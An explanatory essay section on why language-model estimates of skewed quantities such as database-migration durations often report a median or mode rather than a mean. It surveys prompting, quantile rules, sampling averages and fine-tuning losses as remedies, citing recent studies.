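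The formula assumes that every order arrives. When some orders went missing without notice, Gemini 3 Flash earned 35% of the maximum by ordering directly, compared with 22% when the formula used Gemini's forecasts. Over all the problems, Gemini did best when it was shown the formula's recommendation and made the final decision itself.

*Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026) also distinguished between understanding a problem and solving it. Across 70 inventory scenarios, GPT-4o performed about the same whether it received the exact parameters or had to get them through conversation, so missing information wasn't the main difficulty. In one case, its response correctly included a warehouse's 80-unit limit but recommended reordering whenever stock fell to 89 units or below.

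The strongest models of late 2026 may do considerably better than the older or smaller ones used in these experiments. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared 20 models' choices between risky options with those of an agent that maximises expected payoff. Models trained to reason tended to behave rationally, whether they were given the probabilities or a history of outcomes. Conversational models were much less rational and were sensitive to the order and framing of the options.

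A current model can also write the ordering rule instead of placing each order itself. In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a rule that projects how much stock will remain when a new order arrives, adjusts for the uncertainty in that projection, and orders enough to reach a target. Without the uncertainty adjustment, the rule is essentially the same as an existing one from inventory research.

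### From hours per task to a growth rate

Anthropic based a much longer series of calculations on Claude's time estimates. For each of 100,000 user conversations, Claude estimated how many hours "a competent professional" would need to do the work without AI and how many minutes the user had spent doing it with AI. Anthropic asked for a single number each time, without specifying a mode, median or mean.

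Anthropic then sorted the conversations into task types from O*NET, a US catalogue of the tasks in each occupation, and took the median time for each type. The gain for a task type is the logarithm of the time without AI minus the logarithm of the time with it. Task types missing from the sample count as no gain. Anthropic weighted the gains by the share of working time spent on each task and by each occupation's share of US wages. The result is an increase in labour productivity of 1.8% a year over ten years, if everyone adopts AI in that time. The calculation assumes that Claude's estimates are "reliable averages across all instances of each task."

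The number of hours saved across the economy depends on totals, so each task type needs the ratio of its mean times. The ratio of the medians can be higher or lower. If the times are lognormal, with a spread of σ₀ without AI and σ₁ with it, then

ln(ratio of means) = ln(ratio of medians) + (σ₀² − σ₁²)/2

If the two spreads are equal, using medians instead of means doesn't change the speed-up ratio. Suppose a task type has a median of 60 minutes without AI and 12 minutes with it, a fivefold speed-up. If σ₀ is 1 and σ₁ is 0.6, the ratio of the means is 6.9, and the logarithmic gain is 20% larger than the medians suggest. If the spreads are swapped, the ratio is 3.6 and the gain is 20% smaller. The 1.8% would become about 2.2% if every task type followed the first pattern, or 1.4% if every one followed the second.

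Weak evidence suggests that the first pattern is more common. Anthropic (2026) reports that software requests would take people an average of 3.3 hours without AI and personal tasks 1.8 hours, but that both take about 15 minutes with Claude. Times without AI therefore seem to vary more. But these averages compare two kinds of work and don't show the spread within one task type. They are also Claude's estimates, not measured times. Anthropic also couldn't count the time people later spend checking and correcting Claude's work. If a few corrections take very long, the mean time with AI could be far above the median, and the 1.8% would be too high. We would need measured times with and without AI to tell which effect is larger.

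The direction of the error is clearer for Anthropic's estimates of labour costs. Anthropic multiplies the median time for each task by the average wage and then averages the results, which gives $133 for management tasks. If Claude's time estimate for each conversation is right and the times within a task type are skewed toward high values, $133 is too low as an average. If those times are lognormal with σ = 1, the average should be about $219.

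Other choices probably affect the growth figure more. When Anthropic multiplied the gains by Claude's estimated success rates, the 1.8 percentage points fell to 1.2 for ordinary users' conversations and 1.0 for businesses that connect to Claude through their own software. When it also assumed that tasks AI doesn't speed up hold back the rest of a job, the figures fell to 0.8 and 0.6. Without either adjustment, including every rare task type in the larger sample would have raised the result to about 5.

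### Do users ask what the number means?

No known study has tested whether people who receive a model's estimate notice that it could be a mode, a median or a mean, or whether they ask which one it is.

The closest evidence is a classroom experiment by Baek and colleagues, in which 69 participants managed stock for three products. Participants who saw only a formula's recommendation earned an average of 47% of the theoretical maximum. Those who also saw a language model's recommendation and its reasons earned 53%, while the model ordering alone earned 48%. People can therefore improve on a model's orders, in part by intervening when it does not detect a missing delivery.

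But the participants saw demand and remaining stock after every order, so they could soon spot a bad recommendation. A manager who budgets for one database migration sees only one outcome. If the estimate is a correct median, the actual cost will be below it half the time, and the manager will then have no reason to ask whether the estimate was a median or a mean.

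## How far can the wording of the question fix the problem?

A manager who needs an average can ask for one. The request specifies which summary the model should report, but it doesn't change what the model has learned about migrations. In the tests so far, changing the question's format has made little difference to accuracy. Adding information the model lacks, such as the company's records of finished jobs, probably helps more.

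### Asking for the mean by name

The simplest remedy is to ask for the mean duration instead of asking "How long will this migration take?" If the model has the right distribution and has been giving the median when asked for an estimate, its answer should rise from 10 days to 16.5. No known study has tested this remedy on skewed costs or durations.

The request should define the mean, because the word alone may not be enough. One of Renda and colleagues' prompts conflated it with the mode. A clear definition is the total time that 1,000 such migrations would take, divided by 1,000.

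Gneiting's alternative is to announce the scoring rule. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) includes a prompt that tells the model it will face a squared-error penalty, which the mean minimises. But the questions, which were about patients, had yes-or-no answers. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the mean is the probability of "yes", which the standard prompt already requested, so the experiment can't show whether mentioning squared error would move a model from 10 days to 16.5.

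### Calculating the mean from three quantiles

The user can also ask for P10, P50 and P90 and do the averaging separately. A common rule, Swanson's mean, weights them by 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. According to *Reexamining Discrete Approximations*, the oil and gas industry uses it heavily. For the migration it gives

0.3 × 2.8 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 36 = 15.6 days

This estimate is 5% below the true mean of 16.5. Bickel, Lake and Lehman (2011) point out in *Discretization, Simulation, and Swanson's (Inaccurate) Mean* that the rule has no theoretical justification except for the bell curve, where P10 and P90 are equally far from the median, so any equal weights on the two give the mean. For skewed quantities, the rule is an approximation that gets worse as the skew increases.

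Keefer and Bodily (1983) list several alternatives, including one by Pearson and Tukey that weights P5, P50 and P95 by 0.185, 0.63 and 0.185. The table applies both rules to lognormal durations with a median of 10 days:

| σ | P10 (days) | P90 (days) | Swanson's mean | Pearson and Tukey's rule | True mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 19.0 | 11.3 | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 36.0 | 15.6 | 16.2 | 16.5 |
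| 1.5 | 1.5 | 68.4 | 24.9 | 28.3 | 30.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 129.8 | 43.2 | 56.0 | 73.9 |

Neither rule is reliable for the most extreme quantities. *Swanson's rule of thumb* (2022) tests Swanson's weights on power laws and shows that they work well only when the skew is small. With α = 1.3, roughly the value Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted to IT overruns, the estimated mean is 36% too low. If the true mean is infinite, the rule still gives an ordinary-looking number.

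The middle value in Swanson's formula has to be the median. If the user asks for the "most likely" duration instead and enters that answer, 3.7 days, the result falls to 13.1 days. Keefer and Bodily give a separate formula for use with the mode, with a weight of 0.16 on the mode and 0.42 on each of P10 and P90. It gives 16.9 days for the migration.

These errors are small compared with the effect of a wrong distribution. Suppose the model has the right median but halves σ to 0.5. Its P10 is then 5.3 days and its P90 is 19, and Swanson's rule gives 11.3 days. That is almost exactly the mean of the model's distribution, but nearly a third below the true mean. A manager who knows that one migration in ten takes more than a month can see that a P90 of 19 days is wrong, but could not tell from the 11.3-day estimate alone that the distribution was wrong.

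Asking repeatedly might recover some of the missing tail. Epstein and colleagues proposed that each answer draws on only a slice of the model's distribution. They show that, under this theory, the 95% quantile of many stated P95s is the correct P95. If each slice held 65% of the probability, single answers for the migration would range from about 13 to 63 days, with a median of 23, and their 95% quantile would be the correct 52 days. This correction depends entirely on the theory, and it doesn't help if a model gives the same P95 every time.

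### What tests of the format have found

Renda and colleagues compared three ways of asking GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini for a distribution. The models either set the parameters of a curve directly, gave five quantiles from P5 to P95, or gave a mean and a standard deviation. The researchers also varied the system prompt (the general instructions that precede a question), the temperature and the amount of reasoning. They concluded that none of these settings had an important effect on performance. Hobor and colleagues, however, say the same study found modest improvements from some formats.

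This is good evidence that a new format doesn't correct a wrong belief, but weaker evidence about whether a model reports the mean or the median. All three formats produce a full curve, so the study has no condition in which a model just gives "an estimate". The curves also describe uncertainty about a group's average, which is often narrow enough for the mean and median to be nearly equal. With σ = 0.3, they differ by less than 5%.

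The example numbers in a prompt may also affect the answer. The quantile prompt illustrated a skewed quantity with an average home price that had a P50 of $420,000 and a P95 of $680,000. A model that copied this ratio for the migration would give a P95 of 16 days instead of 52, which implies a mean of only 10.4 days. Nobody has tested whether models do this, but prompt writers can easily avoid the risk by leaving out examples or taking them from real records.

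In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), changing the answer format changed the shape of the distribution, but the mean was too low in both formats. Qwen3-14B, a small open model, played survey respondents and answered numerical questions with either any number from 0 to 100 or a multiple of ten. The open format gave smoother distributions, while the fixed options made answers bunch around a few values.

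Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, found larger effects in a different task. They showed models a few points on an unknown curve and asked for its values elsewhere, either in separate requests or all in one list. One version of the prompt warned that many curves would fit the points. When the requests were separate, this warning widened the spread of repeated answers, mostly where the curve was uncertain. An irrelevant warning about food had little effect. When the model gave all its answers in one list, the relevant warning had a much smaller effect. The lists were internally consistent but fitted the given points less well.

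Correct information about the type of curve improved the predictions, and wrong information made them worse. By analogy, telling a model that migration times have a long upper tail could help if that is true, but could inflate the estimate for a routine job. The experiments involved mostly noise-free curves and no written reasoning, so they are only a rough guide to forecasts of costs. They do suggest asking about different jobs in separate conversations. It is probably better to ask for all the quantiles for a single job together, since separate answers could put P90 below P50.

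### Asking for the whole distribution

People describe a distribution better by drawing it than by stating its summary statistics. In an online experiment, 619 adults watched 100 numbers between 1 and 10 flash past and then predicted a new draw of 100 from the same source. Some built a histogram by placing 100 markers in ten columns, while others stated a mean, quantiles or a range. The stated means had an average error 70% larger than that of the histogram means. Ranges that should have held 80% of the numbers held about 82% when they came from histograms, but 48% to 65% when people stated them.

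*Eliciting Expectations* (2024) reports a similar result for percentage changes, such as investment returns. Participants who stated a mean directly gave answers that were much too high on average, while those who built a full distribution gave more accurate means. Explicitly asking for a mean may therefore produce an answer that isn't the mean, and that answer can be too high as well as too low.

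In both experiments, the researchers gave participants the information they needed about the distribution, so the results concern how people express a belief, not how they form one. A model that has learned too little about slow migrations can't put them into a histogram. The range from 1 to 10 also excludes the long tails that make a mean hard to state.

The closest equivalent in a prompt is to ask how many of 100 such migrations would take under 5 days, 5 to 10 days, 10 to 20 days and so on. The last range should have no upper limit, because a list that stops at 50 days suggests nothing takes longer. The user also needs the average duration within that last range.

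*Verbalized Sampling* uses a looser version, in which the model gives several answers with a probability for each. It argues that the most probable reply to a request for one answer is a typical answer, while the most probable reply to a request for a distribution should resemble the distribution learned in pretraining. In creative writing, the prompt made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied and recovered about two thirds of the pretrained model's variety. More capable models gained more. But more varied answers aren't necessarily more accurate. If a model gave 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 days a probability of 25% each, its answer would be very varied, but the mean of 278 days could still be wrong.

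### Scenarios with probabilities

For a planner, the natural form of such a list is a set of scenarios that covers every outcome. Each scenario needs its average duration, or the original problem returns inside the scenarios. The table divides the running example into its fastest half, the next 40% and the slowest tenth:

| Scenario | Probability | Median duration within it (days) | Mean duration within it (days) |
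|---|---|---|---|
| Goes smoothly | 50% | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| Has some problems | 40% | 16.9 | 18.6 |
| Goes badly wrong | 10% | 51.8 | 64.2 |
| Weighted average | | 14.5 | 16.5 |

If a model gives the typical duration of each scenario, its estimate is 12% too low, even with perfect probabilities. Nearly two thirds of the gap comes from the worst scenario. If the model uses its P90 of 36 days as the duration of the bad case, the estimate falls to 12.9 days.

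Asking for probabilities can also make answers worse. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, compared prompts that asked for five estimates with prompts that also asked for a weight for each estimate. Requesting weights raised three measures of error by 2.1 to 3.9 percentage points. The request apparently changed the estimates themselves, since replacing the weighted average with a plain average of the same five estimates changed the errors by less than 0.1 points.

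Jhang's tasks mostly involved probabilities rather than durations, and the five numbers were alternative estimates of one probability, not different possible outcomes. The result is therefore a reason to test scenario prompts before relying on them, but it does not show that they fail. In the same experiments, asking the model to work through a short calculation brought its errors close to zero on problems with a known formula. This supports asking the model to write out the weighted average.

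### Supplying past outcomes

No wording of the question can make up for information in the company's records that the model lacks. A useful prompt would include the number of past jobs, their mean duration, a high quantile and the slowest case. A few examples, like the ten tickets in Anthropic's test, are a poor substitute because such a small sample often includes none of the slowest jobs.

The user can also combine the records with the model's estimate using a formula, instead of putting the records in the prompt. When Renda and colleagues combined o4-mini's curve with five real cases, the result was closer to the truth than the five cases alone in about 70% of comparisons for salaries, company funding and health. With thirty cases, the model's estimate still helped with salaries and funding but not with health, where the combined result was closer in 50% of comparisons. A company with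 only five finished migrations could benefit from a model's estimate, though being closer more often doesn't guarantee a smaller total error.

In *LEAP*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) go further and don't let the model choose the spread. The model reads one piece of evidence at a time and, for a numerical question, reports the value that the evidence points to. Fixed rules then set the standard deviation, starting at 8% of the scale for a direct measurement, 18% for an indirect signal and 45% for background information, and adjust it for the source's age and quality. A formula combines these values with a prior, a starting distribution based on historical data where a reliable record exists.

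LEAP improved all five models' scores on numerical questions compared with a single prompt containing all the evidence. The error score fell from 0.54 to 0.02 for GPT-5.4-mini, but only from 0.259 to 0.258 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Just 52 of the 347 questions were numerical.

In a test on 60 questions of all types, the prior was LEAP's most important component. Removing it lowered LEAP's overall score from 0.73 to 0.64, slightly below the single prompt's 0.65. Adding the same prior to the single prompt raised its score only to 0.67, so how a system uses past data may matter as much as having the data.

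LEAP is a poor fit for skewed quantities because it uses bell curves for all numerical questions, and in a bell curve the mean, median and mode coincide. Its formula weights each source by one divided by its variance. Suppose the migration records supply a prior with a mean of 16.5 days and a standard deviation of 21.6, and a contractor's plan allows 10 days. If the plan counts as an indirect signal, its standard deviation starts at 1.8 days. The plan then gets more than 99% of the weight, so the formula turns a typical value of 10 days into a confident forecast of 10.04 days for the mean.

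LEAP also discards evidence more than four standard deviations from a prior based on data, because such a value often comes from a mistake about units. For the migration, this rule would remove any report of a job that took more than 103 days. Such jobs make up 1% of migrations but 9% of the total days spent.

### Widening the ranges afterwards

Records can also correct the model's ranges after it has answered. Hobor and colleagues did this with conformal prediction, a method that uses past errors to decide how wide a range should be. They set aside 30% of the questions and divided the model's error on each by the width of its stated range. They then chose a multiplier, q, at least as large as about 95% of those scaled errors. For the remaining questions, the new range was the model's point estimate plus or minus q times the stated width. The share of correct answers that fell within the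 ranges had been far too low, but it came close to 95% for most combinations of model and subject.

The multiplier, q, was typically between 2 and 5. Because the method adds q widths on each side, the new ranges are four to ten times as wide as the old ones, not two to five times as Hobor and colleagues write. They recommend at least 15 questions with known answers for each model and subject, but the formula needs at least 19 for 95% coverage. With fewer, it requires an error larger than any in the sample.

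Correct coverage doesn't guarantee a correct mean. Suppose a model forecasts 10 days for every migration, with a 90% range of 4.4 to 22.8 days. With plenty of records, the method gives a q of about 1.4 and changes the range to between −16 and 36 days. The new range covers exactly 90% of migrations, and the other 10% all take longer than 36 days. The point estimate is still 10 days, so a budget based on it is as low as before.

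It helps to widen the range by a ratio, as Epstein and colleagues did by working on a power-of-ten scale, which multiplies the upper end and divides the lower end by the same factor. For the migration the factor is 2.3, and the corrected range is 1.9 to 52 days. Anyone who trusts the median and assumes a lognormal distribution can then calculate the right mean. But if the model's median were 2.4 days, with a range of 0.5 to 12.6 days, the corrected range would be about 0.2 to 36 days, which would also cover 90% of migrations but imply a mean of only 9.3 days.

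A company that has the records can correct the mean directly by multiplying new forecasts by the ratio of total actual time to total forecast time. In the example, the ratio is 1.65, so a forecast of 10 days becomes 16.5. Correcting the mean takes more data than correcting coverage, because rare slow jobs affect the total so much. The ratio's standard error is about a third of its value with 15 jobs and about 13% with 100.

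### Building a small simulation

The remedy that takes the most work is to ask the model for a distribution for each part of the job and have a computer combine them. Suppose the migration has four stages, each lognormal with a median of 2.5 days and σ = 1. Each stage has a mean of 4.1 days, so the total has a mean of 16.5. If the model reports half the true σ for every stage, the simulation gives a mean of 11.3 days, the same wrong answer as before.

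A simulation prevents some arithmetic mistakes. *Making better estimates with scarce information* explains that multiplying single numbers can preserve the mean, but dividing by them can give a mean that is too low. A comment on it adds that the result is an expected value only if the inputs are means. The inputs being multiplied must also be independent.

Suppose the company has 1,000 tables to move and the average speed is 100 tables a day, which suggests the job will take 10 days. If the speed is lognormal with a 90% range of 25 to 250 tables a day, the mean duration is longer, at 16.3 days, because slow runs add more days than fast runs save.

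The simulation also has to include causes that affect several stages at once. If the four stages are independent, the total has a P90 of a little under 30 days. If one cause, such as a poor supplier, slows all of them in the same proportion, the P90 is 36 days. The mean is 16.5 days in both cases, so a shared cause matters more for setting a deadline than for setting a budget.

### A prompt to try

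The prompt below combines several of these remedies but is untested. Before using it for a budget, a company should replace the figures with its own and compare the answers with finished jobs.

> Our engineers will move one database to a new server. Our last 40 migrations took 16 days on average. One in ten took more than 35 days, and the slowest took 110. Forecast how long this migration will take, including failures and long delays. Give P10, P50, P90 and P99 in days. Then divide all possible outcomes into three or four scenarios with probabilities that add up to 100%. For each scenario, give the average duration, not the typical one. Multiply each scenario's probability by its average duration, add the results and show the calculation. Label the total "mean". If it differs much from our past average, explain what makes this migration different.

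## How far can decoding and training fix it?

Averaging many of a model's answers can recover the mean of its own distribution, and training can teach a model to output means directly, though some common training scores would teach it to report the median or the mode instead. Researchers have tested both remedies mainly on ratings with a fixed range, where the mean and the median can't be far apart. Both reduced error, but this is weak evidence that they would raise the forecast for the database migration from 10 days to 16.5.

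### Averaging many answers

Ordinary decoding looks for a probable answer, whatever the penalty for error. Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs*, proposed choosing the answer to suit the penalty. The model answers the same question K times, giving y₁ to y_K. Under squared error, the forecast is the mean of these answers:

(y₁ + y₂ + … + y_K) / K

The best prediction under absolute error is the median of the model's predicted distribution. In one example, a model is given a product review and assigns a probability of 30% to one star, 30% to three stars and 40% to five stars. The most probable rating is 5, the median is 3 and the mean is 3.2.

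Lukasik and colleagues tested the method on star ratings from 1 to 5 and sentence-similarity scores from 0 to 5, using Google's PaLM 2 and FLAN-T5 models. Taking the mean of 16 samples lowered the largest PaLM 2 model's root-mean-square error on similarity from 0.628 to 0.580. On star ratings, taking the median of unadjusted samples changed the average error by no more than 0.004. They report that the benefit shrinks in larger models, which sometimes give less varied answers. Averaging changes nothing if a model gives the same answer every time, as GPT-4o did in some of Jang and colleagues' experiments.

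Sampling 16 answers takes much more compute than sampling one, although the gains on similarity were already small beyond eight. Estimating the mean of a skewed quantity takes far more samples. Even if a model's distribution for the migration is exactly right, the average of 16 samples has a standard error of 5.4 days, a third of the mean. Reducing the error to 5% of the mean takes nearly 700 samples.

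The method can also give probable answers extra weight, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. Lukasik and colleagues' main results use an effective temperature of 0.25. In the earlier example with five possible answers, that setting would cut the mean from 21.4 to 11.5 days. It also increased the largest model's error on similarity from 0.580 to 0.610. A temperature of 1 is the better setting when using this method for a budget.

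Software with access to the model's probabilities can compute a weighted average over a fixed list of values instead of sampling. Eleven evenly spaced scores cover a scale from 0 to 5 well. But a list of durations needs an upper limit, and with a limit of 50 days, the average for the migration is only 12.7 days.

### One absurd answer can ruin the average

Song and Bahri (2025), in *Decoding-based Regression*, trained small networks to write numbers one digit at a time. In one version, the network first writes the sign and the power of ten, so a single wrong digit can make the answer a thousand times too large. It can also give a tiny probability to enormous values even when real outcomes have an upper limit. In their tests, drawing more samples could make the average worse because it raised the chance of including one of these values.

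Suppose a model has the right distribution for the migration, except that one answer in a thousand is a million days. The mean of its answers is then 1,016 days, while the median barely changes. The chance of including a million-day answer is 1.6% for a user who averages 16 answers and 63% for one who averages 1,000.

Song and Bahri reduced the problem by training the network to write each number several times and taking a majority vote on each digit. Too many repetitions could make the task harder to learn. Lowering the temperature or using top-p also filters out absurd values, but it can remove real ones. For example, dropping the slowest tenth of migrations would lower the mean to 11.2 days.

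A limit based on knowledge of the subject is safer. Only about one migration in 6,000 takes more than a year, so discarding answers above 365 days lowers the mean by less than a tenth of a day. This doesn't work for losses from cyber incidents, whose mean can depend mostly on where the analyst puts the limit.

### When the median beats the mean

Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025), in *Probing LLM World Models*, found that the median of repeated answers was usually more accurate than the mean. They asked ten models how many marbles, sweets or coins fit in various containers, what some economic and other figures would be in 2024, and what share of the vote Kamala Harris would win in each US state. Each model reasoned through each question 30 times. The table gives the average miss as a share of the true value:

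| Model and questions | Median | Mean | Greedy answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, containers | 0.49 | 3.12 | 6.55 |
| GPT-4, containers | 1.00 | 1.29 | 1.04 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, vote shares | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4, vote shares | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Always answering zero would score exactly 1.00, so GPT-4's median was no better than that on the containers.

The means did badly on containers because of reasoning mistakes. When asked how many marbles fill a one-cup measure, Mixtral 8x7B gave answers from 0 to 73,384. The largest came from using a cup volume of 3,844 cubic inches, when a real cup holds about 14. The median answer was 81, and the true number was 62. On vote shares, which leave less room for such mistakes, the mean tied with the median for five of the ten models, did better for three and did worse for two.

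The result doesn't apply to expected values. A cup holds a fixed number of marbles, so the spread of answers reflects the model's errors, not variation in the outcome. Percentage error also favours low forecasts, so for a skewed outcome like the migration, the median would score better than the mean even if the model's distribution were exactly right.

Chuang and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the skewness of the answers and the benefit of taking the median. But they measured that benefit relative to taking the most frequent answer, so the finding provides little evidence on whether to use the median or the mean.

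When a model gives several answers, the user should average them if each is a possible duration. If each is instead an attempt to calculate the mean duration, the median is safer because a few errors barely affect it. Suppose a model calculates the mean five times and gets 14, 16, 17, 19 and 16,500 days. The median is a reasonable 17 days, while the average is 3,313. No known study has tested taking the median of several calculated means on skewed costs or durations.

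### Training a model to give the average

Developers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of a particular task. Ordinary fine-tuning uses the same penalty as pretraining, and that penalty does not depend on how far a wrong number is from the right one.

Lukasik, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Better Autoregressive Regression with LLMs via Regression-Aware Fine-Tuning*, replaced that penalty with squared error. The model reads a text and gives a probability p(v) to each value v on a list. Its forecast is the weighted average of those values, and the loss for a recorded outcome y is

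(y − Σ p(v) × v)²

Ordinary fine-tuning can provably fail even when it produces perfect probabilities, if the model then outputs the mode. The mode can differ from the mean by half the largest possible value, as when a quantity is equally likely to be zero or the maximum. Averaging after ordinary fine-tuning is better but sensitive to small errors. With durations of up to 365 days and an extra average penalty of 0.001, the average can still be off by 2.9 days or more in the worst case.

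The new loss depends only on the average, so the individual probabilities can become meaningless. A model could assign a probability of 83.5% to 0 days and 16.5% to 100 days. The average would be the correct 16.5 days, although hardly any migrations take close to 0 or 100 days. A company that trains a model this way shouldn't use the same probabilities to set a deadline.

In *TRACT*, Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025) extended the method to models that reason before answering. They trained two small open models to grade texts from 1 to 5, using about 100,000 examples with scores and reasoning from GPT-4. The loss combines the squared error of the weighted average score with the ordinary penalty on each token.

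The first model was trained on GPT-4's reasoning. On the training examples, its scores had a typical error of 0.12 when it read that reasoning but 0.63 when it used its own. Chiang and colleagues therefore had this model write new reasoning for every example and trained a fresh copy of the original model on it. The error was then 0.45 in both cases. The Mistral model trained this way had an average correlation of 0.650 with the reference scores, compared with 0.557 after ordinary fine-tuning with reasoning and 0.623 after training with squared error but no reasoning.

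As with the software tickets, correlation can't show whether forecasts are too low. TRACT also averages only over the final number, and by then the model's reasoning may already have settled on a typical value.

### Adding a separate output for numbers

In *RELISH*, Su and Lease (2026) attach a small network that reads the language model's internal state and outputs a number directly, instead of having the model write the number as text. They train this network on the correct answers and leave the language model unchanged. Piskorz and colleagues also read the internal state with probes, but trained them to predict the model's own samples.

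They tested it on four models and six datasets of ratings for sentence pairs, translations and computer code. The average root-mean-square error, as a share of the rating scale, was:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, ordinary decoding | 18.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, averaged answers | 17.9% |
| Fine-tuning on the squared error of the average | 15.7% |
| RELISH | 12.6% |

These are substantial improvements, but every rating scale had a fixed maximum. RELISH also needs plenty of data. It did best with more than 512 examples, while regression-aware fine-tuning did best with fewer than 256. A company with 40 finished migrations would have too few examples to expect much from RELISH.

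RELISH's usual loss, the Huber loss, would also be wrong for a budget. It squares small errors but penalises large ones only in proportion to their size, which limits the influence of extreme outcomes. If the switch between the two came at one standard deviation, the best report for the migration would be 13.6 days, between the median and the mean. Su and Lease found that RELISH still beat regression-aware fine-tuning when trained with squared error, so a developer could use squared error without losing that advantage.

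Few of these methods have been applied to durations. *SPR-RAFT* adapts regression-aware fine-tuning to biomedical questions, including how long a clinical trial will run.

*Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context* (Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) did use strongly skewed data. Its models took an Airbnb listing and predicted the distribution of its price over time, or took a question from the programming site Stack Overflow and predicted how long answers would take. The input also included eight similar cases with their recorded quantiles, and 99 special tokens, each of which the model turned into one quantile, from P1 to P99.

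The loss was the absolute difference between the logarithms of the predicted and recorded quantiles. Taking logarithms is safe for quantiles because the logarithm of a P90 is the P90 of the logarithms, which isn't true of a mean.

For a model with four billion parameters, the average percentage error across nine quantiles fell from 30% to 27% on Airbnb prices and from 267% to 84% on response times. Most of the improvement on response times came from the similar cases, which reduced the error to 99% without the special tokens. The ranges also became much narrower, but some may be too narrow, because the main measures don't include coverage, which is how often the true value falls within the range. Training with another loss function produced ranges about 40 times as wide on Airbnb prices and larger percentage errors, but a better score on CRPS, which measures the accuracy of the whole distribution.

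Zhu and colleagues didn't test the accuracy of the mean. A user could estimate the mean by averaging the 99 quantiles, but these leave out the most extreme outcomes. For the migration, 99 correct quantiles average 15.7 days, which is only 5% too low. With σ = 2, they average about 53 days, compared with a true mean of 73.9 days.

### The score decides what a model learns

A developer who trains a model to give a single number has to choose a score, and that choice determines which number the model learns to give. For jobs like the migration, a perfectly trained model would report:

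| Training score | Learned report |
|---|---|
| Squared error in days | 16.5 days |
| Huber loss, changing at one standard deviation | 13.6 days |
| Absolute error in days | 10 days |
| Squared or absolute error on the log scale | 10 days |
| Error as a percentage of the actual duration | 3.7 days |
| A point for choosing the right ten-day band | "0 to 10 days" |

Developers have good reasons to avoid training on squared error in days. Even with a perfect forecast of the mean, the slowest 1% of migrations produce about half of the expected squared error, so a few jobs can dominate training. Training on the logarithm of days is steadier, but it changes the target to the median. For a lognormal quantity, multiplying the median by exp(σ²/2) recovers the mean.

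Benchmarks have a similar effect when developers use them to choose between models. A developer who picks the model with the lowest absolute or percentage error may reject one that estimates means well. Log-scale scores, like the one in QuantSightBench, also favour the median if the model gives only one number. If the model gives a whole distribution, such a score can reward the correct distribution.

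Much of the recent work on training models to forecast uses yes-or-no questions. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains forecasting agents by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat the kinds of answers that were highly rewarded. Its main reward uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The Brier score is a proper score, so stating the true probability gives the best expected score. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model that, after training of this kind, matched the reported accuracy of larger models and was better calibrated.

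Training on probabilities teaches a model little about the size of a loss. It can also leave costly errors in small probabilities. In the security example, a model that puts the yearly chance of an incident at 2% instead of 5% raises its expected Brier penalty by only 0.0009, but lowers its estimate of the expected yearly loss from $370,000 to $148,000.

A user can still estimate the mean from such probabilities by asking for the chance that the migration will take more than 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 365 days. The mean is the area under the curve of these chances, which starts at 100% for zero days. Joining the correct values with straight lines gives 17.7 days, which is slightly too high because the thresholds are far apart.

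Other researchers reward models for forecasting amounts. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) trains a model to predict how much faster code will run after a change. It divides the possible speed-ups into eight bands and mainly rewards the model for choosing the right one. The researchers also tried adding the Brier score or CRPS to the reward, so that it also depends on the probabilities the model gives the other bands. CRPS takes account of the order of the bands, so it penalises a near miss less than a distant one.

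Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, come closest to training a model on whole distributions of amounts. The model gives 12 answers to each question, and the reward for the set is based on CRPS:

half the average distance between answers − the average distance from the answers to the outcome

The second term alone would pull every answer towards the median. The first term balances that pull by rewarding spread, so the set of answers does best when it matches the distribution of outcomes.

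Each answer then earns the amount by which it improves the set. Suppose the answers are 3, 4 and 8, and the outcome is 5. Squared error ranks the 8 last. Under the new reward, 4 and 8 each earn 0.36 and 3 earns only 0.11, because 8 is the only answer above the outcome, while 3 adds little to 4. Rewarding each answer by squared error would instead teach the model to answer 16.5 days every time for the migration, which is right for a budget but useless for judging the risk of a long delay.

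Park and colleagues tested the method on a small open model, averaging 32 answers for each forecast. The average error for a program's running time was 0.011 milliseconds, compared with 0.012 when they rewarded each answer by squared error. For memory use, the error was 29.1 kilobytes, compared with 29.8. Before training, when the model had only examples in the prompt, the memory error was about 346 gigabytes, probably because a few absurd answers distorted the averages.

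Running times and memory use often have long upper tails, but the researchers scored these forecasts by absolute error and rank correlation. Neither measure shows whether the forecasts would add up to the right total. CRPS also penalizes a missing tail only weakly. If a forecast for the migration has the right median but a σ of 0.5 instead of 1, its expected CRPS is only 8% worse, but its mean is 31% too low.

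### The mean of the model's beliefs

Averaging samples estimates the mean of the model's predicted distribution, which may differ from the mean of real outcomes. If the model's predictions about migrations are too optimistic, drawing more samples makes the average more precise but doesn't correct the bias.

Training can change the distribution itself, but only towards the training data. A model trained on project plans with squared error learns the average plan. *GPU Forecasters* trains only on successful measurements, which is reasonable when the question is how fast working code will run. But if a company left failed migrations out of its model's training data, the forecasts would not account for some of the most expensive cases.

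Even complete records can miss the tail. The slowest 1% of migrations take more than 102 days, and a set of 100 migrations has a 37% chance of containing none of them. If the durations in such a set were otherwise perfectly representative, a model trained on it would learn a mean of 15.1 days, about 8% too low.
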